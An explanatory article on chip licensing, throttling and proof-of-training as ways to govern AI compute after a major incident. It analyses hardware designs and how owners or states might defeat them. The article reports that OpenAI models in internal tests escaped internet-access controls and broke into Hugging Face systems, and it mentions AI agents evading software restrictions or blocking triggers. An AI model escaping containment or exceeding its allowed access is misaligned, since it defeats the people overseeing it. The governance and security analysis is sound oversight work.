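# Chip licensing and proof-of-training as tools for governing AI compute after a major incident

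## What are chip licensing and proof-of-training, and why are they discussed after an AI incident?

Chip licensing and proof-of-training are two proposed techniques for governing the computing power behind artificial intelligence. Under chip licensing, an AI chip needs a signed permission to keep working at full speed, and it slows down or stops when the permission expires. Proof-of-training is any protocol by which a developer convinces an outside verifier that a model came from a stated training process, ideally without handing over the model or its data. Both are discussed as possible responses to a serious AI incident. If an incident persuaded a government to limit large training runs, the government would need a way to restrict the use of chips and a way to check what developers were still training.

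### Chips, weights and training runs

An AI chip is a data-centre accelerator, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, that performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a training run is the process that sets them. The chips pass a batch of examples through the model, measure how far the output falls from the target, work out which small change to each weight would shrink the error, and make all those changes. They repeat this with new batches for months. Anyone who copies the resulting file of weights has the model. Running a finished model to answer questions is called inference. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a company with millions of users also needs a great many chips for inference. These are often the same chips used for training, which makes it harder to restrict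 training alone.

Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total over the run is its training compute. For a sense of scale, the statistician William Fithian of the University of California, Berkeley, told the science magazine Nautilus in November 2026 that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, at a Texas data centre larger than Central Park. Suppose, to keep the numbers round, that each chip gets through 10^15 useful operations a second. Five months is about 1.3 × 10^7 seconds, so:

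10^5 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 1.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

The assumed speed could easily be off by a factor of two or three, but the trade-off between chips and time would still hold. Someone with 1,000 of the same chips would need a hundred times as long for the same run, or about forty years.

### Why govern compute at all?

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* summarizes the usual case for controlling compute rather than data or algorithms. Chips, unlike data and algorithms, are hard to copy, and a government can withhold them. It can also find them in large numbers, because a frontier training run needs a big, power-hungry building full of them, and it can measure their operations per second, memory and links to other chips. Developers also can't do without them. By the board's figures, the compute used in frontier training has doubled roughly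 every six months for a decade, an increase of about a millionfold.

The chip supply chain also depends on a few companies. The board says TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. According to Fithian, a single Dutch company makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print these chips, and a single German company makes the mirrors inside those machines. He also says chip purchases leave a paper trail because chips are expensive capital goods, and a business that buys $10 million worth of computers will normally declare them to get the tax savings.

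This is a good argument for large runs and a weaker one for everything else, and it has some holes even for large runs. One is renting. A developer who can't import chips can hire time on chips in another country, and the US government has gone after exactly this. Its export rule of 19 November 2026, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that provides more than a certain amount of remote compute to companies with headquarters in China. (An export licence is a legal permission to ship goods, and its force depends on officials and courts. A chip licence is a piece of data that the chip itself needs, again and again, for as long as it runs.)

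The other weakness is growth in compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a verified pause between the United States and China, in which each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training happens only in audited clusters. Compute keeps growing during the pause even if everyone complies, so a secret project that breaks out later catches up with the frozen frontier sooner than one that breaks out on the first day, although the gap in capability is the same. The forty years in the example above also shrink with every new generation of chips, so a single inventory at the start of a pause is not enough.

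A count of operations doesn't show what they were used for. An inspector who knows that a cluster performed 10^26 FLOP last month still doesn't know whether it trained a new model or answered customers' questions. Proof-of-training is an attempt to provide that information.

### Four pieces of cryptography

Both tools rely on a few standard cryptographic methods, and a house sale by sealed bids is enough to explain them.

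A **cryptographic hash** is a short, fixed-length string that a computer calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string. Changing even one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. A single line of characters can therefore identify a buyer's forty-page offer for the house.

The buyer can use a hash to make a **commitment**. She publishes the hash of her offer before the deadline and keeps the offer itself secret. When the seller opens the bids, the buyer reveals the document and everyone recalculates the hash, which won't match if she has changed the price. House prices are easy to guess, so a rival could hash every plausible offer until one matched. She prevents this by adding a long random number to the document before hashing it. A developer can commit to training data and saved weights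 in the same way during a training run, and can't swap them afterwards without detection. The commitment fixes what the developer claims, but whether the claim is true has to be checked separately.

A **digital signature** shows who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer has two linked keys, one private and one public, and uses the private key to compute a signature from the message. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. A chip licence is a short message signed by the licensing authority, and the chip checks the signature with a public key stored inside it.

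A **zero-knowledge proof** goes further than a commitment by proving something about the hidden value without revealing anything else about it. Say the seller will consider only bids above a reserve price, and wants to know before the opening whether a bid qualifies. The buyer can prove that the price behind her published fingerprint is above the reserve. Someone with a lower bid would have almost no chance of producing a convincing proof. For an AI model, the statement to prove would be much longer, such as "the weights behind this commitment are what you get by running this procedure on the data behind that commitment". The method can handle this in principle, but the obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proof.

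### One tool stops chips, the other explains a run

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts twenty hardware mechanisms by purpose into monitoring, which detects what compute is being used for; verification, which proves that claims of compliance are true; and enforcement, which constrains or penalises those who don't comply. *Beyond Training* (2026), a similar taxonomy for models already in use, includes a side-by-side comparison showing that Ansari classes proof-of-training as verification and hardware off-switches as enforcement. A chip licence belongs with the off-switches, but it stops the chip by default unless the authority renews it, so nobody has to send a stop command to the right chip, as an ordinary off-switch requires.

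Suppose a government licenses 20,000 of a company's chips and lets the licences on the rest lapse. If the mechanism works, the company can use at most as much computing as 20,000 chips times their speed times the licensed hours. That limit is very useful in an emergency, but the government still doesn't know what the chips are being used for. The licence would be equally valid whether they were running a hospital's chatbot or training the kind of model that caused the alarm.

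A proof-of-training, by contrast, lets a company show that a certain model came from a certain run, on specified data, using no more than the permitted compute. If the company starts a run ten times larger the next morning, the protocol cannot interrupt it. A regulator that learned of the breach would need another way to stop it, such as a court order, an inspector with access to the power supply, or a licence due to expire.

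In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday, published a plan to pause the training of frontier models for about ten years. Chipmakers would stop producing chips capable of such training and switch to "inference-only" chips, which could run existing models but would be impractical for training new ones. As Fithian concedes in the Nautilus interview, replacing the existing training-capable chips takes time, and somebody has to govern them in the meantime. Chip licences might serve that purpose if they can be enforced on existing chips, and proofs of training could help verify any training runs the agreement still allowed.

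### What an incident changes

"Major incident" here means an event in which AI systems cause serious harm, or escape their developer's control in a way that could have caused it. The event must also alarm governments enough that they consider limiting large training runs, because an event that alarms no government creates no demand for chip licensing or proof-of-training.

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. This incident prompted the present debate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world, and evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed.

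OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. One week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), it had 1,134 signatories at launch, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, finds the wording slightly vague, which is fair, since the signatories didn't specify which tools to build first. Still, the statement is quite a clear admission, by the people with the best view of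 the industry, that the government does not currently have the means to carry out a slowdown if it wants one.

Critics responded immediately. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, formerly of Microsoft, pointed out that the signatories run these companies and could just stop. Others suspected established firms of trying to shut out new competitors. Better verification helps at least partly with Catalini's objection, because a rival's restraint is easier to rely on when it can be checked. It also helps with Sinofsky's, if one accepts the signatories' premise that a company that stops alone only loses its place. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation in those terms. Verification does not address the concern about shutting out competitors, and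 chip licensing may well make it worse, since whoever issues the licences also decides who gets to train.

Legislators responded about as quickly as the employees. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that by 24 August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was seeking new containment language in a pending AI bill because of the breach. In early September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a common framework for pacing, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). Neither step limited training compute. In November, Nautilus wrote that the governments of the United States and China had so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

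A less clear case began on 13 November, when the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights across the United States. Within days, systems failed at JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, among others. Nautilus mentions the outages as a source of fears about AI-powered attacks. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has since told House lawmakers that these were separate outages caused by maintenance and technical changes, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). The organisations themselves blamed problems such as a software bug and an internal update. Some experts remain unconvinced. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), the security executive T.J. Marlin calls pure coincidence on this scale statistically improbable and infers that the failures had something in common.

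He may be right about that, but a common cause needn't be an attacker. It could be the one Clayton himself describes, that many organisations were hurrying to patch old systems at the same time. Senator Mark Warner thinks AI is behind the hurry, because it now finds vulnerabilities faster than anyone can comfortably fix them. AI may therefore have contributed indirectly, but nobody has publicly shown that an AI agent took down any of these systems, so on present evidence the outages don't count as an AI incident. They still led to demands in Congress for an immediate briefing, while the transport secretary was saying that the root cause of the flight stoppage was not yet clear. A government could come under pressure to restrict AI before it knows whether AI was responsible.

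Holliday thinks political will is possibly the hardest part of a pause, but that it could shift within months if attacks began to cripple critical infrastructure. The hardware would take longer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects sophisticated on-chip verification to take a few years to develop and spread across enough of the world's compute. The experts it consulted disagreed about versions that rival states could rely on. Optimists estimated two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists said it couldn't be done at all. The board would start with cruder methods, such as self-reporting and audit trails that are hard to falsify.

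Fithian accepts that the verification tools are unfinished but is less worried about it. He argues that a serious violation would use about 100,000 chips for months, which even imperfect checks should catch. His argument would be weaker if frontier training came to need much less compute, or if a violator could split the training across several sites.

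## How would a licence switch a single chip on and off?

Most published designs for chip licences are versions of offline licensing, in which the chip itself checks a signed licence and needs no live connection to the licensing authority. The licence can arrive over a network or on a memory stick.

Two American think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed the idea in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) compares it to the keys that unlock paid software, except that the owner has to keep renewing the key. A security module on each chip would check that the licence and the firmware were up to date, and block the chip if they weren't. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages a chip, and the manufacturer can replace it with a signed update. Both reports cover many mechanisms and leave the engineering of this one fairly open.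 Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) details the simplest version he could devise, which might need only a firmware update on chips people already own.

### One licence, step by step

A licence in Petrie's design contains the ID number of one chip, a serial number for the licence itself, and a usage allowance, which is the amount of work the chip may do before it needs another licence. He measures the allowance in clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock, so counting it down is nearly the same as counting time. His example grants 10^15 cycles. At an assumed 1.5 billion ticks a second, that gives:

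10^15 cycles ÷ (1.5 × 10^9 cycles per second) ≈ 670,000 seconds

This is a little under eight days. The authority signs the file with its private key and sends it to the owner, who loads it onto the chip. The rest is automatic:

1. When the chip starts, it confirms that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature and then looks in its permanent memory for a licence.
2. It compares the device ID in the licence with its own, and checks that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before. It also rejects absurd allowances, such as negative ones, and verifies the authority's signature with a public key stored in the firmware.
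3. If all of this succeeds, the chip records the serial number as used and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. While the chip works, it subtracts the cycles it spends.
5. At zero it halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it outputs an error message and does no further computation until a valid licence arrives.

The checks in step 2 block some obvious ways to reuse a licence. Without the device ID, one licence would unlock thousands of chips, and without the rising serial number, an owner could reload the same licence every week.

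The serial number helps only if the chip has a reliable record of past licences. As a fallback for chips without suitable memory, Petrie proposes that the chip generate a new random number at each start and put it in a request, which the owner forwards to the authority. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the chip accepts no other. Old licences are useless because the chip will practically never generate the same number twice. However, the owner needs a new signature at every start, whereas an authority can issue serial-numbered licences in batches.

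Even with numbered licences, switching the chip off forfeits whatever remains of the current licence. This is a small nuisance for an honest owner, and avoiding it would require memory that only the chip can rewrite.

Clock cycles are a crude measure, since the clock ticks whether the chip is training a model or waiting for data. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them and he only wanted to turn chips on and off. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a budget in FLOP instead. This is closer to what a government would want to limit, but the firmware or hardware must keep a trustworthy count of the chip's arithmetic operations. Clock cycles seem the better choice for a first version.

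### What the chip must already contain

The design relies on security features that the chip must have before the update arrives. Petrie lists five and rates how much each matters.

| Hardware feature | What it is for | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Stops the chip from starting with altered firmware, or with an older version that needs no licence | High |
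| Permanent memory that an attacker can't easily modify | Holds the device ID and the record of used licences | High, unless the chip requests a new licence at every start |
| Attestation of firmware version and licence use | Gives the authority signed evidence that old firmware no longer works on the chip and that the owner is not hoarding licences | Medium |
| Redundant usage meters | Make tampering with one meter visible, because the readings then disagree | Medium |
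| Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing | Leaves traces for inspectors, or destroys the chip during an attack | Medium |

The scheme also needs rollback protection, because the manufacturer's older firmware still carries a valid signature. With a signature check alone, an owner could reinstall last year's version and escape the scheme. The chip therefore keeps a counter that can only go up and that records the lowest firmware version it may run. Somebody has to advance this counter after the update. The authority could confirm the change through attestation, a signed statement by the chip about its identity or the software it runs.

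Nvidia's product brief for the H100, a widely used AI chip, mentions verified firmware and rollback protection. Because rollback protection requires secure permanent memory, Petrie infers that the H100 has every feature he rates as highly important. The inference is reasonable, but the public documentation is very thin, and he can't tell how much of that memory is free, which determines how often a chip can take a new licence.

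If the spare memory consists of one-time fuses, the chip has to blow at least one for each licence it uses. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. Over a five-year working life, a chip with 100 fuses could accept one licence every 18 days on average, and a chip with 20 fuses could accept one every three months. Each licence would have to last until the next one, so a government that stopped issuing them might wait weeks or months for the last chips to use up their licences.

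### Why the permission expires

Letting every chip run until it receives a stop command would be unreliable, because the owner controls every route by which the command could reach the chip. An owner who expects a command can unplug the network cable or move the machines into a shielded room. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, concludes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, offline and in an unknown place. He uses a dead man's switch instead, like the pedal that stops a train when the driver's foot comes off it. The chip stops unless it receives a new licence, so an owner who blocks all messages also blocks the licence that would keep it running.

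Expiry also means that a chip stops working if a fault at the authority prevents renewal, just as it would if the authority refused. If the licensing office loses its network connection for long enough, hospitals and banks lose their AI systems too. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, and emergency delivery by satellite link or by carrying storage devices to the site. Longer licences make such accidents less likely, but they also delay a deliberate stop.

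*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls offline licensing a controllable "pause button". That description is a bit generous, since the pause begins only when the allowances already issued run out. An owner who expected a pause would try to collect as many as possible. To counter this, Petrie's firmware design has the authority demand attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before granting more. The random-number method makes hoarding harder because a licence works only for a request the chip has made, but the authority would still have to limit how much allowance a chip could build up.

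Licences also give an authority leverage over an owner who hasn't broken any compute limit. CNAS suggests withholding them from chip users who refuse to take part in legally required verification. A regulator could therefore withhold licences to make a reluctant developer produce a proof-of-training.

### Ten thousand switches on one chip

The firmware version has one licence check, so anyone who bypasses it can use the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 design instead spreads thousands of tiny "security blocks" across the chip, each with its own random-number generator, usage allowance and hard-wired copy of the authority's public key.

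The random-number method, only a fallback in the firmware design, is the main method here. A block's allowance is zero when the power comes on. The block generates a 128-bit random number, the owner passes it to the authority, and the authority returns a licence for exactly that number. The block checks the signature, adds the allowance and then subtracts one for every operation it lets through. If a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, renewed twice a day for five years, they would use about 3.7 × 10^13 licences, and the chance that a new random number matched any of the old ones would be around 10^-25.

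Each block also performs a small function that the chip needs. In Petrie's minimal example, the block routes packets of data, sending them left if the first bit of the address is 0 and right if it is 1. When the allowance reaches zero, the routing stops and the computation comes out wrong. An attacker would need to disable most of the blocks without damaging the routing circuits next to them, which is physically much harder than defeating one check.

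The extra circuitry costs surprisingly little. Checking a signature takes roughly 9,000 logic gates at about four transistors each, and Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 4 × 10^8 transistors

4 × 10^8 ÷ (8 × 10^10) = 0.005, or 0.5%

This figure is a share of the chip's transistors, and it equals the share of the chip's area only if the blocks are as densely packed as the rest of the chip. Even if the share of the area were twice as large, it would still be small.

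Layout, reliability and licence traffic are probably the bigger practical problems. Petrie says that fitting in thousands of blocks could complicate the physical layout and that a flaw in them could lock out a legitimate owner. A 128-bit number takes 16 bytes, so a chip with 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kilobytes per renewal. (Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes fits 1,000 blocks better.) A data centre with 100,000 such chips would need a billion signatures each round, or about 12,000 a second if the licences were daily. Servers can do that, but the firmware design requires far less, since in its simplest form an owner could email a list of device IDs.

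Some data centres also have no outside connection on purpose, and Petrie reasonably raises the concern that their operators may not like the chips exporting data. The random number in a licence request looks exactly like a fragment of encrypted data, so a guard inspecting the outgoing file couldn't easily tell it from a piece of a stolen model.

Security blocks are circuits that the chip designer has to include before manufacture, so, unlike the firmware design, they can't be added to existing chips.

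### Halting or slowing down

Petrie's chips halt when the allowance runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a less strict licence, which allows a set number of operations or memory transfers. After that, the chip either shuts down or continues at reduced capacity.

The effect of withholding a licence depends on how much the chip slows down. At 1% of normal speed, 100,000 unlicensed chips would do the work of 1,000 licensed ones, so a five-month training run would take about forty years. The chips could still run diagnostics, save files or answer a few urgent queries. At 20%, the same run would take 25 months, which a determined developer might accept.

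*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, July 2026) proposes slowing a chip's memory system with four controls that no software can reach. Two of them change the size and delay of the L2 cache, which stores recently used data on the chip. The others limit how fast data leaves that cache and how many parts of a smaller memory inside the processor cores the chip can access at once. The strongest controls each cut performance to about 20% of normal. The proposal mainly responds to a different worry, that an AI agent could get past its software restrictions.

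The controls were tested in a simulation of Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, on the two phases of inference: prefill, when the model processes the whole prompt at once, and decode, when it generates the answer piece by piece. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed prefill by 80% and decode by only 3%. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed decode by 80% and prefill by 3%.

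This selectivity might make it possible to restrict training and leave existing services running. Training consists largely of big matrix multiplications that resemble prefill, so a smaller cache might slow it severely while chatbots went on producing text. This is a guess, because the simulated workloads were inference. Chatbots also use prefill to process their prompts, so they could slow down too, and a developer could rewrite the training software to need less cache.

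The controls are small, at roughly 10,000 one-bit storage elements each or fewer, and they act quickly. The slowest takes about 80,000 clock cycles to take full effect. Ma and Forzani convert this to 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles a second it is about 57 microseconds, so their figure seems to be too high by a factor of about a thousand. Either delay is negligible for a training run that lasts months.

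Something still has to trigger the slowdown. Ma and Forzani consider detection on the chip itself, which would need better methods for interpreting what a model is doing, and a signed trigger from an outside authority. They acknowledge that an AI model or a human adversary might block the outside trigger. An expiring licence would avoid that problem if the chip slowed down when the licence lapsed. Owners would probably object less to their chips slowing after a missed renewal than to their chips stopping completely.

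### Intel already sold something similar

Chip companies have used licences for commercial reasons. Intel's On Demand service let customers pay to activate features already built into its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors, such as circuits that speed up the movement of data. Customers could buy a feature once or pay according to use, and the pay-per-use version more closely resembles a chip licence.

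Intel on Demand activated features on one processor at a time. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Finalizes 'Intel on Demand' Pay-As-You-Go Mechanism for CPUs*, the processor needed a certificate and a licence file to unlock a particular feature on a particular socket. In Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand*, a guide for its own servers, the administrator reads the processor's ID number, downloads an activation key and uploads it through the server's management page. These steps are quite close to the first half of Petrie's procedure.

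Intel seems to have abandoned the service. It archived the public software repository in November 2025 and removed most of the documentation, from which Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* concludes that the service is dead. Customers had complained about paying again for hardware they had already bought. On Demand is decent evidence that a manufacturer can tie a signed permission to one processor and deliver it through ordinary server tools. But it provides little evidence about whether the lock would survive a determined attack. Customers who didn't unlock a data accelerator still had a working processor, so they had much less reason to break the lock than the owner of a halted AI chip would.

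### Licensing only certain runs

Each of these licences covers the whole chip, so withholding it stops every use at once. Petrie suggests later security blocks could accept licences for particular model weights or approved workloads. An authority could then keep existing services running and refuse permission for anything new.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) builds the same idea into a larger system called FlexHEG. It puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which can read all data going in and out of the chip. This processor can therefore apply rules that depend on the work being done, such as requiring no licence below a certain amount of training compute. A university group could train small models without a licence, while a frontier run would halt unless its owner held an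 unexpired one.

No single chip does enough computation to come near a frontier threshold, so the guarantee processors have to add up the work done across many chips. The design lets them do this by exchanging authenticated messages and combining their records across any number of devices. Deciding which computations belong to the same run is difficult, because a developer could train for a month, save the weights, and continue the next day under another name. Enforcing the rule would require tracking the weights from one job to the next, which is far harder than counting clock cycles.

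FlexHEG would also have a second expiry date, for firmware. Guarantee processors could require an update at regular intervals, for example every three months, and block the chip if the owner didn't install it. This would bring new rules to every working chip. Petrie and colleagues want the interval to be adjustable, so that an authority could shorten it in a crisis. But if the shorter interval arrived by firmware update, as seems likely, some chips might not receive it for three months.

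The approach could reduce how much information an authority has to hold. The firmware design requires the authority to know who owns each chip. In contrast, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an earlier description of FlexHEG, argues that checking compliance on the chip would make central chip registries and even human inspections unnecessary. That seems optimistic for a system that hasn't yet faced a serious attacker.

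### What the requests would reveal

US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as O'Gara and colleagues note. That threshold is a convenient size for an example. Assume that a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which is plausible for an H100 in a well-run training job. Over thirty days it performs:

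4 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 2.6 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^21 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs:

10^26 ÷ (1.04 × 10^21) ≈ 96,000 chip-months

The developer could use 96,000 chips for one month, 32,000 for three months or 8,000 for a year. If each licence covered 10^15 cycles, the authority would sign roughly 375,000 licences in every case.

The authority would learn from these requests how many licensed chips each owner was keeping active, and would notice if a company that had declared 20,000 chips suddenly wanted licences for 30,000. It could also work out the most computing that the licences allowed, but it would have to use the chip's theoretical peak rather than the rate a developer typically achieves. If that peak is 10^15 FLOP per second, 96,000 chip-months allow up to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. To be certain nobody reached 10^26 FLOP, the authority would have to stop at about 39,000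 chip-months. Licences denominated in FLOP would remove most of the gap between the computing allowed and the computing developers typically achieve.

The authority still couldn't tell from the requests whether the chips were training or serving customers, whose programs they were running, whether they were connected to one another, or whether they were idle. If twelve firms with 8,000 chips each could link their data centres well enough, they could finish the run together in a month, and the authority would see twelve unremarkable customers. Petrie would allow the authority to ask for the purpose and location on the application form, but signing a licence doesn't verify either answer.

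Chips that stop sending requests are even harder to interpret. The owner may have scrapped or stored them, or a thief may have them but be unable to use them. They may also be running at full speed because somebody has defeated the licence check. Only an inspection could establish which of these has happened.

In the same example, suppose the authority stops signing licences just after the 96,000 chips start their one-month run, each with a fresh eight-day licence and one spare. The chips would keep running for about fifteen days and complete half the run.

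## How secure would a licensed chip have to be?

Those chips would stop after fifteen days only if their owner did not tamper with the licence check. Unlike a remote intruder, an owner can take a chip to a laboratory, work on it in private for months, and replace it if it breaks. CNAS warns that commercial versions of the necessary security features are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Nvidia's features on the H100, for example, are meant to let cloud customers share machines safely. RAND concluded, as Ansari reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) describes the same weakness in trusted execution environments, the protected areas of a processor that shield code and data from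 the rest of the machine. They rely on the manufacturer being honest and on everyone with physical access to the hardware behaving well.

An owner who wants to escape a limit on training has to free thousands of chips, whereas a thief who wants a model's weights may need to break into only one. Petrie therefore aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and assumes the main opponent is a secret, non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion. If the project spends half of this on finding a way past the lock, the other half could free 10,000 chips at $50,000 each, or a million at $500 each. The cost of freeing each further chip therefore matters much more than the cost of freeing the first, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of it. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) think states can probably defeat the best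 existing enclosures, but they can't say at what cost per device.

### How hard would the owner try?

CNAS distinguishes three settings, which it calls minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. An "adversary" is anyone trying to get around the mechanism, including an ordinary company that dislikes a regulation. In a minimally adversarial setting, the chip's owner has little wish to cheat, so existing security features may be enough. A covert adversary will cheat if it is unlikely to be found out, while an open adversary no longer cares whether it is found out.

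Petrie and Aarne treat a company under domestic regulation as a covert adversary. It has to limit knowledge of its cheating to a few trusted employees, because any of them might report it. That group can be larger than one might expect, since dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A state that has signed a treaty and wants the other signatories to keep believing in the treaty is also a covert adversary, but it may have hundreds of specialists. If it openly abandons the treaty, it can use thousands.

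Ansari sorts adversaries by their resources. Commercial actors would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks, which existing techniques can address in principle. Well-funded non-state groups could also attack the hardware, but only selectively. States have specialised laboratories that can probably defeat any single chip, but Ansari considers doing this to thousands of chips one at a time economically implausible. The greater danger from states is interference with the design or the factory, which would affect a whole production run. Ansari concludes that cheating should cost the first two groups more than compliance, and that cheating by a state should leave evidence.

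The standard for states is too low in one case, because evidence deters a state only while it wants to stay in the agreement. A hidden group with smuggled chips doesn't fear evidence either, since no inspector knows where to find it. Combining the two classifications gives four cases:

| Owner of the chips | What holds the owner back | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Company under domestic regulation | Penalties, whistleblowers, inspections | Verified firmware, and seals that show interference |
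| Hidden group with smuggled chips | Very little | Chips that cost more to free than they are worth, or that disable themselves |
| State inside a treaty | Fear of exposure | Tamper evidence, inspections, and checks on design and manufacture |
| State that has openly left a treaty | Nothing in the treaty | Chips that disable themselves before even a state laboratory can free them |

### Firmware, keys and circuits

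A firmware flaw is the easiest weakness to exploit at scale, because an exploit that works on one chip will probably work on every chip of that type. Signature checks, rollback protection and compulsory updates work well together if defenders find the flaw first. But an owner who has already used the flaw to disable the licence check can probably also ignore the update that fixes it.

A licensed chip's public and private keys need different protection. The public key, used to check licences, isn't secret, so the chip only has to prevent anyone from replacing it. Petrie's design wires this key permanently into the circuits, and because the key is public, an attacker who examines them learns nothing useful. Attestation needs a private key, which the manufacturer fuses into the chip. Anyone who extracted it could sign false statements that appear to come from that chip. If every chip has its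 own private key, each theft compromises only one chip.

Against physical interference, Petrie relies on the thousands of separate security blocks. Suppose an attacker can bypass one block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time, and has to bypass all 10,000. The chance of freeing the whole chip is:

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

This is about one chip in 22,000. The real odds could be much worse for the defender, because the calculation treats each attempt as independent, and a mistake shared by all the blocks would let an attacker through them all at once. Petrie proposes mixing several designs on one chip, with different cryptographic methods, some of them resistant to quantum computers.

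Some blocks would use no cryptography. Each would share a secret string of 10,000 bits with the authority, and each monthly licence would have to contain 50 of those bits, which the block would choose at random. After about 100 licences, or roughly eight years, someone who had recorded them all would know at most half the string. (Petrie gives five years, presumably to leave room for restarts.) The next licence would still contain about 25 unknown bits, which gives about 34 million possibilities. Trying them all at one a second would take about a year. That isn't very strong for a single block, but it doesn't depend on any mathematical problem remaining hard to solve.

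Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a well-protected block. The signature check alone takes about 36,000 of them, so the doubt seems justified. However, blocks five times as large would still use only 2.5% of an H100's transistors. Part of the objection concerns attacks that extract secrets, but Petrie's main design keeps no secrets on the chip. The remaining worry is that small blocks have little protection against deliberate disturbance. Testing this requires real chips with these blocks, and nobody has made any yet.

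### An enclosure that erases its keys

FlexHEG, the proposal that pairs each AI chip with a guarantee processor, relies mainly on a sealed enclosure to protect both. Sensors in the enclosure detect intrusions, for instance through a fine conducting mesh whose electrical properties change if someone breaks it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. If they detect an intrusion, the enclosure erases the secrets inside, including the private key the device uses to sign its statements.

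Erasing the key is enough when the owner needs to keep proving compliance, because the opened device can no longer do so. An open adversary doesn't need that proof and may still have a working AI chip. Petrie and colleagues therefore include an optional stronger response, in which the enclosure also destroys the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. They keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can use it to destroy owners' chips remotely.

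Similar enclosures already protect the small processors that handle cryptographic keys. According to Petrie and Aarne, four such devices on sale in April 2025 held the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. An AI chip is much harder to seal because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out of the enclosure without leaving an opening for attackers.

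Repairs may be a bigger problem than heat. Meta's training run for Llama 3 used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected ones. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 54 interruptions a day. Not all of them would require a technician to open anything, but frequent repairs could let an owner disguise tampering as maintenance. Sealing a whole rack in one enclosure would be quicker to engineer, but one faulty part could then put many chips out of use, and an attacker would have to defeat only one barrier to reach them all. Ansari also notes that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure, which Petrie's scattered blocks avoid. A chip could have both, but this would take more engineering.

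A tamper-evident enclosure is simpler because it only has to record an intrusion, not stop it in time. It could probably do without the battery and the self-destruct mechanism. CNAS proposes starting with firmware updates that add an early form of licence, then making chips tamper-evident, and working towards full tamper-proofing in later generations to reduce the need for physical inspections.

### Checking a rival's chips

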